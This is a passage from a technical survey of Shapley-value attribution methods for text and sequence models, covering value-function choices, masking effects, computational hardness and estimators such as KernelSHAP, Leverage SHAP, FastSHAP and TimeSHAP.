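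This doesn't contradict the null-player axiom, which concerns v, not f. As Janzing and colleagues explain, the conditional v depends on x₂ even though the model doesn't. The baseline result is odd too, because it depends on the choice of baseline. With (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), every attribution would be zero, since the baseline would be identical to the case.

Sequences often contain inputs that nearly duplicate each other. A diagnosis and the drug doctors prescribe for it may appear together in almost every record, and a heart rate at 10:00 is usually close to the one at 9:00. If a model relies only on the diagnosis, the marginal version assigns the drug no credit, while the conditional version assigns it nearly half.

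### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed for years about which answer is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one by assuming the inputs were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right definition, on the causal grounds that changing one input of a program does not change the others.

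Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version because it credits inputs that the model never uses. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available variables. The conditional version also credited the other seven. This could mislead an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden variable. Adding a tiny amount of noise, enough to make every value unique, would have given all ten variables identical attributions.

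Sundararajan and Najmi also criticize the marginal version. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ and both inputs equal 2. In the data, x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases, x₂ is 2 in 10%, and each is otherwise 1. The marginal attributions are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂, although the inputs have the same value and the model treats them alike. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry and prefer a single baseline, which would give the two inputs equal credit if their baseline values were equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal split makes sense because the rarer value does more to explain why this output differs from the average. Their reply seems right for comparisons with an average case, but an analyst with one particular comparison in mind has good reason to use a baseline.

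The main argument for the conditional version is that the alternatives run the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (the "manifold" is the region where real data lie). They generated 10,000 cases, each with 20 noisy readings of a hidden state that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the cases, the first five readings showed the opposite state from the rest, and a detector learned to pick out these outliers without error. A correct explanation would give the five largest attributions to those five readings. The marginal version failed to do so in about a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was most, because it combined readings from different cases and so created new outliers. The conditional version made far fewer mistakes, though it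 was helped by the fact that Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their artificial data.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. One of its examples shows how correlation between inputs changes the attributions. The model is f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each input has a mean of 0, and each equals 1 in the case to be explained. The marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If the inputs are normally distributed, x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional attributions work out to 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

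They then compared the versions on two practical tasks. In one, they ranked the inputs of a model that predicts loan default by Shapley value, then set the top inputs to their averages one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered an applicant's predicted risk much more than following the conditional one, because some steps in the conditional ranking changed inputs that the model hardly used. An applicant who wants a different decision from this model therefore needs attributions that are "true to the model".

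The other task was to find genes that affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking, which was "true to the data", recovered more of the 40 because it also credited informative genes that the model had not used. Switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes had a similar effect, even with marginal attributions.

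This is a sensible division, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also treats the two versions as answers to different questions. But both of Chen and colleagues' tasks used linear models, which extend predictably to combinations of inputs absent from their training data. A transformer may not, so attributions that are true to the model can reflect its behavior on nonsensical inputs. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) consider the conditional version too dependent on the data distribution. They keep the marginal approach but evaluate the model only on realistic inputs, which still requires a way to decide which inputs are realistic.

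### How text models respond to missing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem using a classifier that rates the sentiment of single words. The word is the only player, so its attribution is its score minus the score of a mask token. The classifier never saw a mask token while learning to rate sentiment, so the mask token's score depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. If the mask token scores 0.3 after one training run and 0.7 after another, a word that scores 0.9 both times has an attribution of 0.6 after the first run and 0.2 after the second. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, but here much of it reflects those accidents.

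Hase and colleagues then compared five ways to remove words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, two encoders, on two classification tasks. With each method, they removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they blocked attention or inserted mask tokens. Deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking attention, and zero vectors lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model, which resembles the conditional approach, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This last result is probably weak evidence about the effect of unnatural inputs. A plausible word can have the wrong meaning, as when "dull" replaces "great", and accuracy then falls because the classifier responds sensibly to the changed sentence.

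To address this problem, Hase and colleagues added a copy of every example to its training batch, with the same label but most of the words removed. This improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points, and the differences among the removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on whole texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Random factors may still affect the attributions, so the researchers don't claim to have solved the problem completely.

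Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, examined the most extreme case, in which every token is masked. A reasonable model that sees only the length of a text should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa models with ordinary training did worse. This matters for Shapley values because the model's output on the fully masked text is v(∅), the starting value for every order in which tokens are added.

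Madsen and colleagues masked tokens in half of each training batch, at rates from 0% to 100%. On 16 datasets, this fixed the fully masked case without reducing accuracy on whole texts. A statistical test of the models' internal activity often flagged masked inputs as unfamiliar after ordinary training, but rarely after the new training. However, the method relies on a mask token that the model has already partly learned, so it doesn't carry over directly to decoders. For these, Madsen and colleagues suggest teaching the model a mask token in an extra round of pretraining, or stating in the prompt that some of the content is redacted.

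More recent work with a decoder is less encouraging. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, replaced words in medical exam questions with a made-up placeholder word and gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much this changed the overall frequencies of the model's answers, on a scale where 0 means no change. Retraining the model on altered questions still left a change of 0.17 on one dataset and 0.15 on another. The same kind of retraining had reduced the change from 0.17 to 0.0007 for a classifier of brain scans.

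These results count against the claim in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that a mask token removes a word's meaning from a language model's input without introducing unnatural artifacts. The claim may hold for a model with suitable training, but an analyst has to test it for each model and placeholder.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation. They leave the model unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its output scores, so that its answers on damaged inputs agree better with its answers on intact ones. They report that this often works better than retraining, though not for the brain scans. Their measure is fairly lenient, because the overall frequencies of the answers can match even if the model is wrong on many individual inputs. The correction also requires the model's output scores, which some online services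 don't provide.

Training with masks also changes what the Shapley values measure. Ideally, a model trained this way outputs the probability of each label given the words that remain. Frye and colleagues show that the conditional value function approaches the same probability when a model is accurate enough. In the example of the exact copy, a model trained with masks would learn to use x₂ whenever x₁ is masked, so x₂ would receive credit even with a fixed mask as the baseline. That credit would be true to both the data and the retrained model, but it wouldn't explain the original model's decisions.

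In general, a model that behaves differently on altered inputs than on ordinary ones can make its attributions misleading.

### Neutral wording as a baseline

An analyst who can't retrain the model can at least avoid strange placeholders by writing the replacement text by hand, as Chen and Guo did in the FinBERT example. They replaced "earnings" with "financial statement" and "for this quarter" with "for this year", and deleted "strong". The resulting baseline, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scored close to zero, so the model apparently read it as neutral. But the baseline isn't quite grammatical, and neither are some of the sentences that mix original and replacement text.

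Chen and Guo defend baseline Shapley values with a set of additional axioms based on financial reasoning. Each requires the attributions to follow a pattern in the model's scores if that pattern holds whatever the rest of the text says:

- If a word never lowers the score compared with its baseline, its attribution is not negative.
- If one word always scores at least as high as another in the same place, it receives at least as large an attribution there.
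- If the step from mild to strong wording never adds more than the step from neutral to mild, the attributions show the same diminishing returns. A matching axiom covers increasing returns.
- If including one word instead of another never gives a lower score, the first word receives at least as much credit as the second.
- If a word raises one model's score at least as much as another model's, its attribution is at least as large in the first model.

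The proofs work because a Shapley value is a positively weighted average of score differences, so an inequality that holds for every difference also holds for the average. The conditional version gives no such guarantee. In the exact-copy example with x₁ = x₂ = 0, x₂ receives −1/4, although changing it never lowers the model's score.

The examples fit what an investor might expect. In a positive statement about Tesla, "gross margin" received 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04. In otherwise identical news about stable earnings, "earnings" received 0.61 for Coca-Cola and 0.36 for Amazon, which investors expect to grow.

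However, Shapley values fail one plausible axiom. Chen and Guo show that they can't support a comparison between different words in different models, such as "gross margin" for Amazon and "earnings" for Tesla. Suppose "gross margin" adds 0.5 to Amazon's score on its own but nothing when a second word is present, while "earnings" adds 0.4 to Tesla's score on its own and 0.8 when a second word is present. "Gross margin" has the larger effect alone, but its Shapley value is only 0.25, compared with 0.6 for "earnings".

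In a larger test, Chen and Guo used the risk sections of companies' annual reports. They treated each risk heading and all the text under it as one player, had GPT-5.2 rate the total risk from 0 to 10, and averaged the attributions over 30 runs. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022 scored 10.0 against an empty baseline, with attributions of 4.04 for credit risks, 2.75 for market and liquidity risks, and 0.22 for general risks. For the shoe company Crocs, the baseline was the previous year's report, so the attributions are for the change in risk since that year. Economic risks received −0.70 as the pandemic eased, and financial and accounting risks received 2.80 after the company borrowed heavily for an acquisition.

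Removing the headings with the most credit changed the score more than removing those with the least. This check used the same baselines as the attributions, so it couldn't reveal a poor choice of baseline. Chen and Guo also take the high credit for liquidity and interest-rate problems as a sign that the method captured what brought Silicon Valley Bank down in March 2023. But GPT-5.2 was released well after the collapse, and its training data may have included accounts of it. If so, the attributions could accurately account for the model's rating but show little about how much risk a reader could have found in the report at the time.

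## Estimating the values by sampling and regression

The players and the value function determine the Shapley values, but computing them from the formula takes 2^n model runs for n players, or about 1.6 × 10^60 for a text of 200 tokens. For texts of ordinary length, the analyst has to either use the model's structure to compute the values faster or estimate them.

### When exact calculation is feasible

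There is probably no fast way to compute exact Shapley values for neural networks in general. Marzouk and colleagues studied sigmoid networks and recurrent networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. They proved that the computation for these models is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as the input grows. The result holds even with a fixed baseline, the simplest of the value functions.

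The proof uses a voting problem. Each voter has some number of votes, and a motion passes if the votes in favor reach a quota. If three voters have 4, 4 and 1 votes and the quota is 8, the third voter never affects the outcome. With many voters, it is hard to determine whether a given voter ever affects the outcome, because the answer can depend on whether the votes of some subset of the others add up to one particular total. Marzouk and colleagues construct networks that imitate such a vote, so that a voter's Shapley value shows whether that voter ever affects the outcome. A fast way to compute the value would therefore also be a fast way to solve the voting problem.

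These theorems aren't stated for transformers, but the argument should apply to them too, because attention with equal weights can average the votes of all the tokens, and a later layer can compare the average with a quota.

Some simpler sequence models allow exact calculation. A weighted automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and multiplies its current state by a matrix for each symbol, so its output is a product of one matrix per position. In essence, an algorithm can add the matrices for "present" and "absent" at each position, then multiply the sums. Expanding that product would give one term for each of the 2^n coalitions, but the multiplication takes only n steps. The algorithm also has to count the players present, because the Shapley weights depend on coalition size. Marzouk and colleagues show that the baseline version can be computed in time polynomial in the sequence length.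 The same is true of the marginal version if the data follow a hidden Markov model. The conditional version is still hard to compute for the same automata and data.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extends the marginal result to tensor trains, which are chains of small numerical arrays, and to linear recurrent networks, which have no ReLU or similar operation between steps. It also studies binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. For these, the problem is hard even with one hidden layer, but limiting the width, the number of units per layer, makes it easier. The bound on the computing time contains the factor R^W, where W is the width and R is the number of inputs that must be on for a unit to switch on. If R is 10, this factor is 1,000 for a width of 3 but 10^100 for a width of 100. Transformers are usually hundreds or thousands of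 units wide, and most don't have binary weights, so the result doesn't provide a practical way to compute their Shapley values.

All the hardness results concern the worst case. A particular trained network may have structure that makes its values easier to compute. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact values for neural networks on datasets where this was previously infeasible. Marzouk and colleagues leave open how well a fast algorithm could approximate the values when exact calculation is hard.

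### Permutation sampling

The most direct estimate follows from the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders. Instead of using all n! orders, the analyst uses a random sample of them:

1. Run the model with every player absent and record v(∅).
2. Put the players in a random order.
3. Add the first player, run the model again and record the change in the score. Do the same for each later player until all are present.
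4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new orders, then average the changes recorded for each player.

Estimates from randomly sampled token orders are right on average, and they satisfy completeness exactly, as any average over orders does. With 200 tokens, each order takes 199 new runs, since the scores with no tokens and with all tokens are the same for every order. A sample of 100 orders takes about 20,000 runs.

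The error depends on how much a token's marginal contribution varies between orders. If the contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 across 100 sampled orders, the standard error of its average is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. Halving this error would take four times as many runs.

An error of 0.05 hardly matters for a token with a value of 2, but it can easily change the order of tokens with similar values. The table shows the chance of ranking two tokens in the wrong order, assuming their errors are independent and normally distributed. The last column gives the number of runs needed to reduce that chance to 5%.

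| True difference between two tokens | Chance of the wrong order with 100 orders | Runs needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 39% | 673,000 |
| 0.05 | 24% | 108,000 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 27,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.2% | 6,700 |

If many tokens have similar values, random error has probably inflated the estimate for the token that ranks first.

A simple way to improve the estimate is to use each order in reverse as well. In the "not good film" example, the order "not, good, film" gave contributions of −1, −1 and 0, and the reverse order gave −4, +2 and 0. Their averages are −2.5 for "not", 0.5 for "good" and 0 for "film", which are the exact Shapley values. Averaging an order with its reverse gives exact values whenever no interaction involves more than two players. The player that arrives second gets the whole interaction, so each player gets it in one of the two orders and half of it on average.

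### KernelSHAP

In permutation sampling, each new score helps estimate the values of only two players, the one who has just arrived and the one who arrives next. KernelSHAP uses each score to estimate all the values together. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values are the solution to a regression problem, a result that Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, trace to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues.

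Suppose we try to predict the score of every coalition by adding up one number per player present. Unless the players have no interactions, some predictions will be wrong. The regression chooses the numbers that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors while satisfying completeness:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Big[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

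The weights come from the Shapley kernel, where s is the number of players in the coalition:

$$w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

With four players, there are four coalitions of size 1, six of size 2 and four of size 3. The weights are 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4, 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8 and 3/(4 × 3 × 1) = 1/4. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the regression must match those two scores exactly.

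To see why these weights produce Shapley values, imagine transferring a little credit from player j to player i. The total stays the same, and so do the predictions for coalitions that contain both players or neither. Only the predictions for coalitions with exactly one of them change. At the best fit, a tiny transfer in either direction can't reduce the error. Setting its effect to zero gives

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\big]$$

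Subtracting Shapley's formula for j from his formula for i gives the same expression, because the scores of coalitions containing both players or neither cancel. The regression and Shapley's formula therefore give the same difference between any two players' values and the same total, so their values are identical.

In the film example, T is either empty or contains only "film", and each case has a weight of 1/2. Replacing "good" with "not" lowers the score from 2 to −1 in both cases, so the value of "not" must be 3 lower than that of "good", which matches their values of −2.5 and 0.5. These values predict the scores of single words poorly, since "good" alone scores 2 but has a value of 0.5. The regression gives the exact Shapley values even when no set of additive numbers fits the scores well.

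Solving the full regression would still require evaluating every coalition, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel and fits the regression to that sample. With 200 tokens, about half of the sampled coalitions keep at most ten tokens or remove at most ten.

The analyst can choose the number of runs, but too few may leave the values poorly determined. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) studied whether adding adjectives such as "academic" or "bold" to a prompt changes how well language models answer multiple-choice questions. The study used 100 adjectives and 200 sampled coalitions per question, or two runs for each unknown value. Each run scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Malmqvist compared the adjectives' rankings across models and found correlations near zero for most pairs, such as 0.12 between Phi-3 and Llama-3-70B.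 He concluded that the influential words differ from model to model, but estimation noise also pushes such correlations toward zero. Averaging over questions doesn't fully remove this effect, because the study measured impact by the mean absolute Shapley value, and taking absolute values keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling. A second set of samples from the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

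### Better samples of coalitions

Paired sampling is one of the most effective improvements to KernelSHAP. Whenever the analyst runs a coalition S, they also run its complement, the players that S leaves out. This reduces noise because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the scores of complementary coalitions. Pairing cancels anything the two scores have in common, which would otherwise add noise to the estimates.

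If interactions involve at most two players, the difference in value between a coalition and its complement is exactly additive, so paired KernelSHAP recovers the exact Shapley values once the sample contains enough different coalitions to solve the equations. *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* (2025) analyzes this case for both KernelSHAP and permutation sampling. For more general games, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proves that pairing lowers the variance of a modified, unbiased KernelSHAP under a certain condition, even after counting the extra runs. In experiments, pairing improved ordinary KernelSHAP by a similar amount.

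Musco and Witter changed how often each coalition size is sampled. KernelSHAP chooses its sampling probabilities heuristically. Their method, Leverage SHAP, uses a more principled choice from statistics called leverage scores, which measure how much a data point can influence a regression. Musco and Witter prove that a coalition's leverage score is one divided by the number of coalitions of its size, so the method doesn't need to compute 2^n scores separately. It draws a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1, then draws a random subset of that size. It adjusts the regression weights to correct for the different sampling probabilities, and it also uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. With 200 tokens, only 10% of its coalitions keep or remove ten tokens or fewer, compared with half for KernelSHAP.

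The method has a formal guarantee. Let E be the weighted squared error in the regression over all coalitions, φ the exact Shapley values and φ̃ the estimates. With a number of runs on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ), the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$E(\tilde\phi)\le(1+\epsilon)\,E(\phi)$$

For 200 tokens, with ε and δ both set to 0.1, the expression for the number of runs comes to about 21,500 times an unspecified constant.

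This guarantee is about how well the estimates predict coalition scores. Musco and Witter derive from it a bound on the attributions themselves:

$$\sum_i(\phi_i-\tilde\phi_i)^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2$$

Here γ compares the part of the scores that the additive fit misses with the part that it captures. If the players have no interactions, γ is 0 and the estimates are exact. In the film example γ is about 0.87, so with ε = 0.1 the bound allows an overall error of about 30% of the size of the attributions. Because the bound covers all players together, it allows a large relative error for a token with a small value and doesn't guarantee the ranking. Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing a small relative error is NP-hard, because the estimate would have to be exactly zero for a voter who never matters, which would again solve the voting problem.

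Musco and Witter measured the errors on eight tabular datasets, using decision-tree models because fast algorithms can compute their exact Shapley values. On average, Leverage SHAP had half the error of the optimized KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP software. On the dataset with the largest errors, with ten runs per player, the mean squared error relative to the exact values was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimized version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP, which corresponds to a typical overall error of about 12%. Pairing alone reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more, so it accounts for much of the improvement over the basic version. Leverage SHAP is also more accurate than KernelSHAP on neural networks, as measured against the exact values from *Verified SHAP*.

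KernelSHAP lacked a comparable guarantee partly because of a gap in the theory. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) fills that gap by giving sample sizes at which the usual formula for sampling error becomes reliable. These sizes grow as n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP. They are sufficient but may not be necessary, so they don't prove that KernelSHAP needs more runs than Leverage SHAP.

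Newer methods approximate the sampled scores with something more flexible than a simple sum, then compute the Shapley values of that approximation. *ShapleyOG* (2026) describes versions that use polynomials (PolySHAP), collections of decision trees (Regression MSR) and Gaussian processes, which also provide uncertainty estimates. The extra flexibility can cause bias. According to *ShaplEIG* (2026), KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP approach the exact values as the number of runs grows, but a tree-based approximation doesn't by default. It needs a second step that estimates the Shapley values of its errors and adds them to the first estimates, which works because Shapley values are linear. In the *Verified SHAP* tests on neural networks, the tree-based method's accuracy varied widely between datasets.

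*ShapleyOG* also points out that the older sampling schemes fix their rules before any scores are computed and distinguish coalitions only by size. Even if only five of 200 tokens appear to matter in the first runs, these schemes still sample all 200 in the same way. *ShaplEIG* and *ShapleyOG* instead use the scores so far to choose which coalitions to run next.

### Unstable rankings on text

Yang, Yin and colleagues tested how much sampling error affects explanations of text in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023). They used BERT classifiers to judge whether a Yelp review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. They explained 500 examples from each task five times, changing only the random seed that determines the sample. The table gives the results for the Yelp reviews.

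| Method | Rank correlation between two seeds | Tokens shared by the two top fives | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 runs | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 runs | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 runs | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 runs, a common setting, two explanations of the same prediction typically shared only one of their five most important tokens. Even with 2,000 runs, the correlation was slightly below the 0.40 that Yang and colleagues consider acceptable. The results for sentence pairs were better but followed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.24, 0.52 and 0.76 for the three KernelSHAP settings. Stability also fell as texts became longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens.

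Yang and colleagues suggest that the instability comes from short phrases with a large effect on the prediction. A phrase affects the score only if all its words are present, and a small sample may include few coalitions that contain them all. Yang and colleagues apparently drew coalitions from the kernel without pairing, so a more recent estimator would probably need fewer runs for the same stability.

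Mean squared difference, the usual measure of accuracy, can hide this problem. With only 25 runs on the Yelp reviews, KernelSHAP's mean squared difference between seeds rounded to 0.00, but the rank correlation was 0.04. If all the estimates are close to zero, two sets of them will be close to each other even if their rankings are almost unrelated. An analyst who wants to name the most important words should therefore compare rankings from several seeds.

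### Estimators that learn from many inputs

The methods so far repeat the estimation for every new text. An analyst with thousands of predictions to explain can instead train a second network, called an explainer, to output all the Shapley values for an input in one pass.

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains the explainer without any correct Shapley values. Each training step picks an input and a random coalition, then runs the original model on that coalition. The loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the sum of the explainer's values for the players present. This is the KernelSHAP regression averaged over many inputs. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible explainer outputs exact Shapley values. To enforce completeness, *FastSHAP* divides any gap in the total equally among the players, a correction that Jethani and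 colleagues prove can only bring the estimates closer to the true values.

On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 inputs, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy, or 250 to 1,000 with pairing. Permutation sampling with reversed orders needed 200 to 500. For images, FastSHAP explained 1,000 pictures in about 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took about 7.6 hours on one dataset and 18 hours on another. But FastSHAP also needed 11.6 hours of training on the first dataset and 2.4 hours on the second. Including training, FastSHAP takes less total time than KernelSHAP after about 1,500 images on the first dataset and 130 on the second.

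Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, applied the same approach to transformers that divide an image into 196 patches, about as many players as in a 200-token text. They estimate that their explainer was as accurate as KernelSHAP with roughly 120,000 runs. They also prove a bound on its average error:

$$\text{average error}\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(L-L^*)}$$

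Here d is the number of patches, H is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), L is the explainer's expected loss, and L* is the loss that the exact Shapley values would have. For 196 patches, the square root of 2H is about 3.4. The bound implies that the error disappears as L approaches L*, which justifies the training method. However, an analyst can't use it to determine how large the error is, because L* is normally unknown. Interactions keep L* above zero, so a loss that has stopped falling could be close to L* or well above it.

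For text, Yang and colleagues first computed reference values with 25 sampled orders per text, then trained a BERT model to predict them. The model predicted values for a new text in under 50 milliseconds. Its rankings correlated with the reference values at 0.61 on Yelp reviews and 0.42 on sentence pairs, compared with 0.51 and 0.60 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 runs. Their adaptation of FastSHAP to text reached only 0.18 and 0.23, probably because memory limits allowed just 32 coalitions per text during training.

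About 5,000 Yelp reviews were enough to train the explainer well. Computing their reference values would take about 255 hours on one graphics processor, at 184 seconds per review, and each new classifier normally needs its own set of values.

A trained explainer always gives the same answer for the same text, but that answer may be inaccurate, and it depends on randomness in training. When Yang and colleagues trained the explainer several times on the full dataset, the correlation between the resulting rankings was only about 0.77. Errors are a particular risk for words that were rare in training, and a few sampled orders for the text being explained can help correct the explainer's output. On the Yelp reviews, adding two orders raised the correlation with the reference from 0.61 to 0.64, while two orders without the explainer gave 0.52.

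### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

All of these methods estimate the Shapley values of a particular value function. More runs bring the estimates closer to those values and reduce the noise from randomly drawn replacement inputs or randomly generated answers, but more runs don't bring the values of one value function closer to those of another. In the earlier example with two identical inputs, the unused copy has a value of 0 in the marginal version and 1/4 in the conditional version, however large the sample.

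Jethani and colleagues tested this separation on data from a bank's marketing campaign. They trained FastSHAP with a fixed baseline, with the marginal value function and with an approximation of the conditional one. FastSHAP estimated all three sets of values accurately, and in each case the sampling methods needed at least 200 runs to match it. Low estimation error is therefore no evidence that the analyst has chosen the right value function. Nor is agreement between estimates repeated with new seeds, since every repetition uses the same value function.

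Comparisons between explanation tools can easily confuse differences caused by the value function with differences caused by the estimation algorithm. *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* mentions that TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for decision trees, can give different results from sampling methods mainly because it uses a form of the conditional value function, while they usually use the marginal one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tries to avoid this confusion by estimating several kinds of Shapley value with the same type of learned explainer, so that differences are less likely to come from the algorithm.

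Computing time can still influence the choice of value function. By default, FastSHAP approximates the conditional version with a second model trained on incomplete inputs. Jethani and colleagues justify this default partly by its speed, since it needs a single run per coalition, while the marginal version averages over many replacement inputs. An analyst who accepts the default to save time may get attributions that credit inputs the original model never uses.

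## Faster methods that use the structure of sequences

KernelSHAP and permutation sampling treat the players as an unordered set, but sequences have structure. A bank's record of a customer has an order, and most of the old logins in it have little to do with today's payment. In a document, words belong to sentences and sentences to paragraphs. Several methods use this structure to reduce the number of coalitions. They save a great deal of time, but mostly by changing the cooperative game, so their results can differ from the ordinary Shapley values even without sampling error.

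### Merging the distant past

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) explains a recurrent network that detects when a fraudster has taken over someone's bank account. Running KernelSHAP on only the latest event would leave the hidden state fixed, so earlier events would get no credit for what they contribute through it. TimeSHAP instead alters the whole sequence, replacing absent entries with averages from the training data. It can give values to variables, events or single cells.

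The median sequence had about 139 events, or 2^139 coalitions. TimeSHAP therefore merges the distant past into one player before it values the events:

1. Split the sequence just before the latest event and treat the older and recent parts as two players.
2. Compute the exact Shapley value of the older part, which takes only four coalitions.
3. If this value is smaller than a chosen tolerance, ignoring its sign, merge the older part. Otherwise, move the split back by one event and repeat.

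The value in step 2 is the average of what the older part adds on its own and what it adds to the recent part:

$$\phi_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{old})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{all})-v(\text{recent})\big]$$

The search takes a number of runs proportional to the length of the sequence.

Bento and colleagues used about 20 million logins, transactions and changes to account settings. They tested the merging on 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged as fraud, with up to 32,000 coalitions per explanation, which is enough to compute exact values for about 15 players.

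| Tolerance | Median number of players | Sequences short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

They chose a tolerance of 0.025. The relative standard deviation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so even at this setting the standard deviation between runs was about as large as the mean value. Events with values close to zero probably account for part of this, since a small mean inflates the ratio.

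The table shows how stable the values are, but not how much accuracy is lost by merging. Bento and colleagues don't compare the merged results with exact values for the full sequences, although they could have done so for the shortest 10%. Merging could introduce errors because the tolerance applies to the old events jointly. If one old event raises the fraud score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, their joint value can be zero, and both are then merged and lose their separate values. Like any grouping of players, merging can also change the credit given to recent events that interact with old ones.

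Computing values for single cells requires more merging. Bento and colleagues give the example of a grid with 60 events and ten variables, in which the oldest 53 events form one player. TimeSHAP gives a cell its own value only if both its event and its variable have values above a threshold. If two events and three variables qualify, the six cells where they cross become separate players. The remaining cells of each qualifying event or variable form one player, which adds five more. The distant past is another player, and all other cells form the last one. This makes 13 players and 8,192 coalitions, compared with 2^600 coalitions for the full grid. But the method can miss an important cell if other cells of the same event or variable cancel its effect.

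In one sequence of 286 events with a fraud score of 0.84, TimeSHAP merged the oldest 277. The largest value, 0.48, went to a change in account settings four events before the current transaction. A login and several transactions followed it, a familiar pattern in stolen accounts. The current transaction received only 0.001, since the earlier events were enough to produce a high score. Across all flagged sequences, the current event received 41% of the credit on average. The customer's age also had a high value, and a later audit, which didn't depend on the attributions, found that the model raised more false alarms for older customers.

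A simpler option divides the whole sequence into windows and makes each window a player. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* that WindowSHAP does this, and either replaces absent windows or samples their contents. Dividing 24 hourly readings into six windows of four hours reduces the number of coalitions from about 16.8 million to 64, but all the readings in a window then share one Shapley value.

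### From passages down to words

With text, the analyst can first compute Shapley values for whole passages and then look inside only the important ones. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) does this for models that answer questions from long documents. It samples random orders of the passages, selects the passages whose values exceed a threshold, and repeats the process for the sentences and then the words inside them. Passages below the threshold remain in the calculation, but each is added or removed as a whole.

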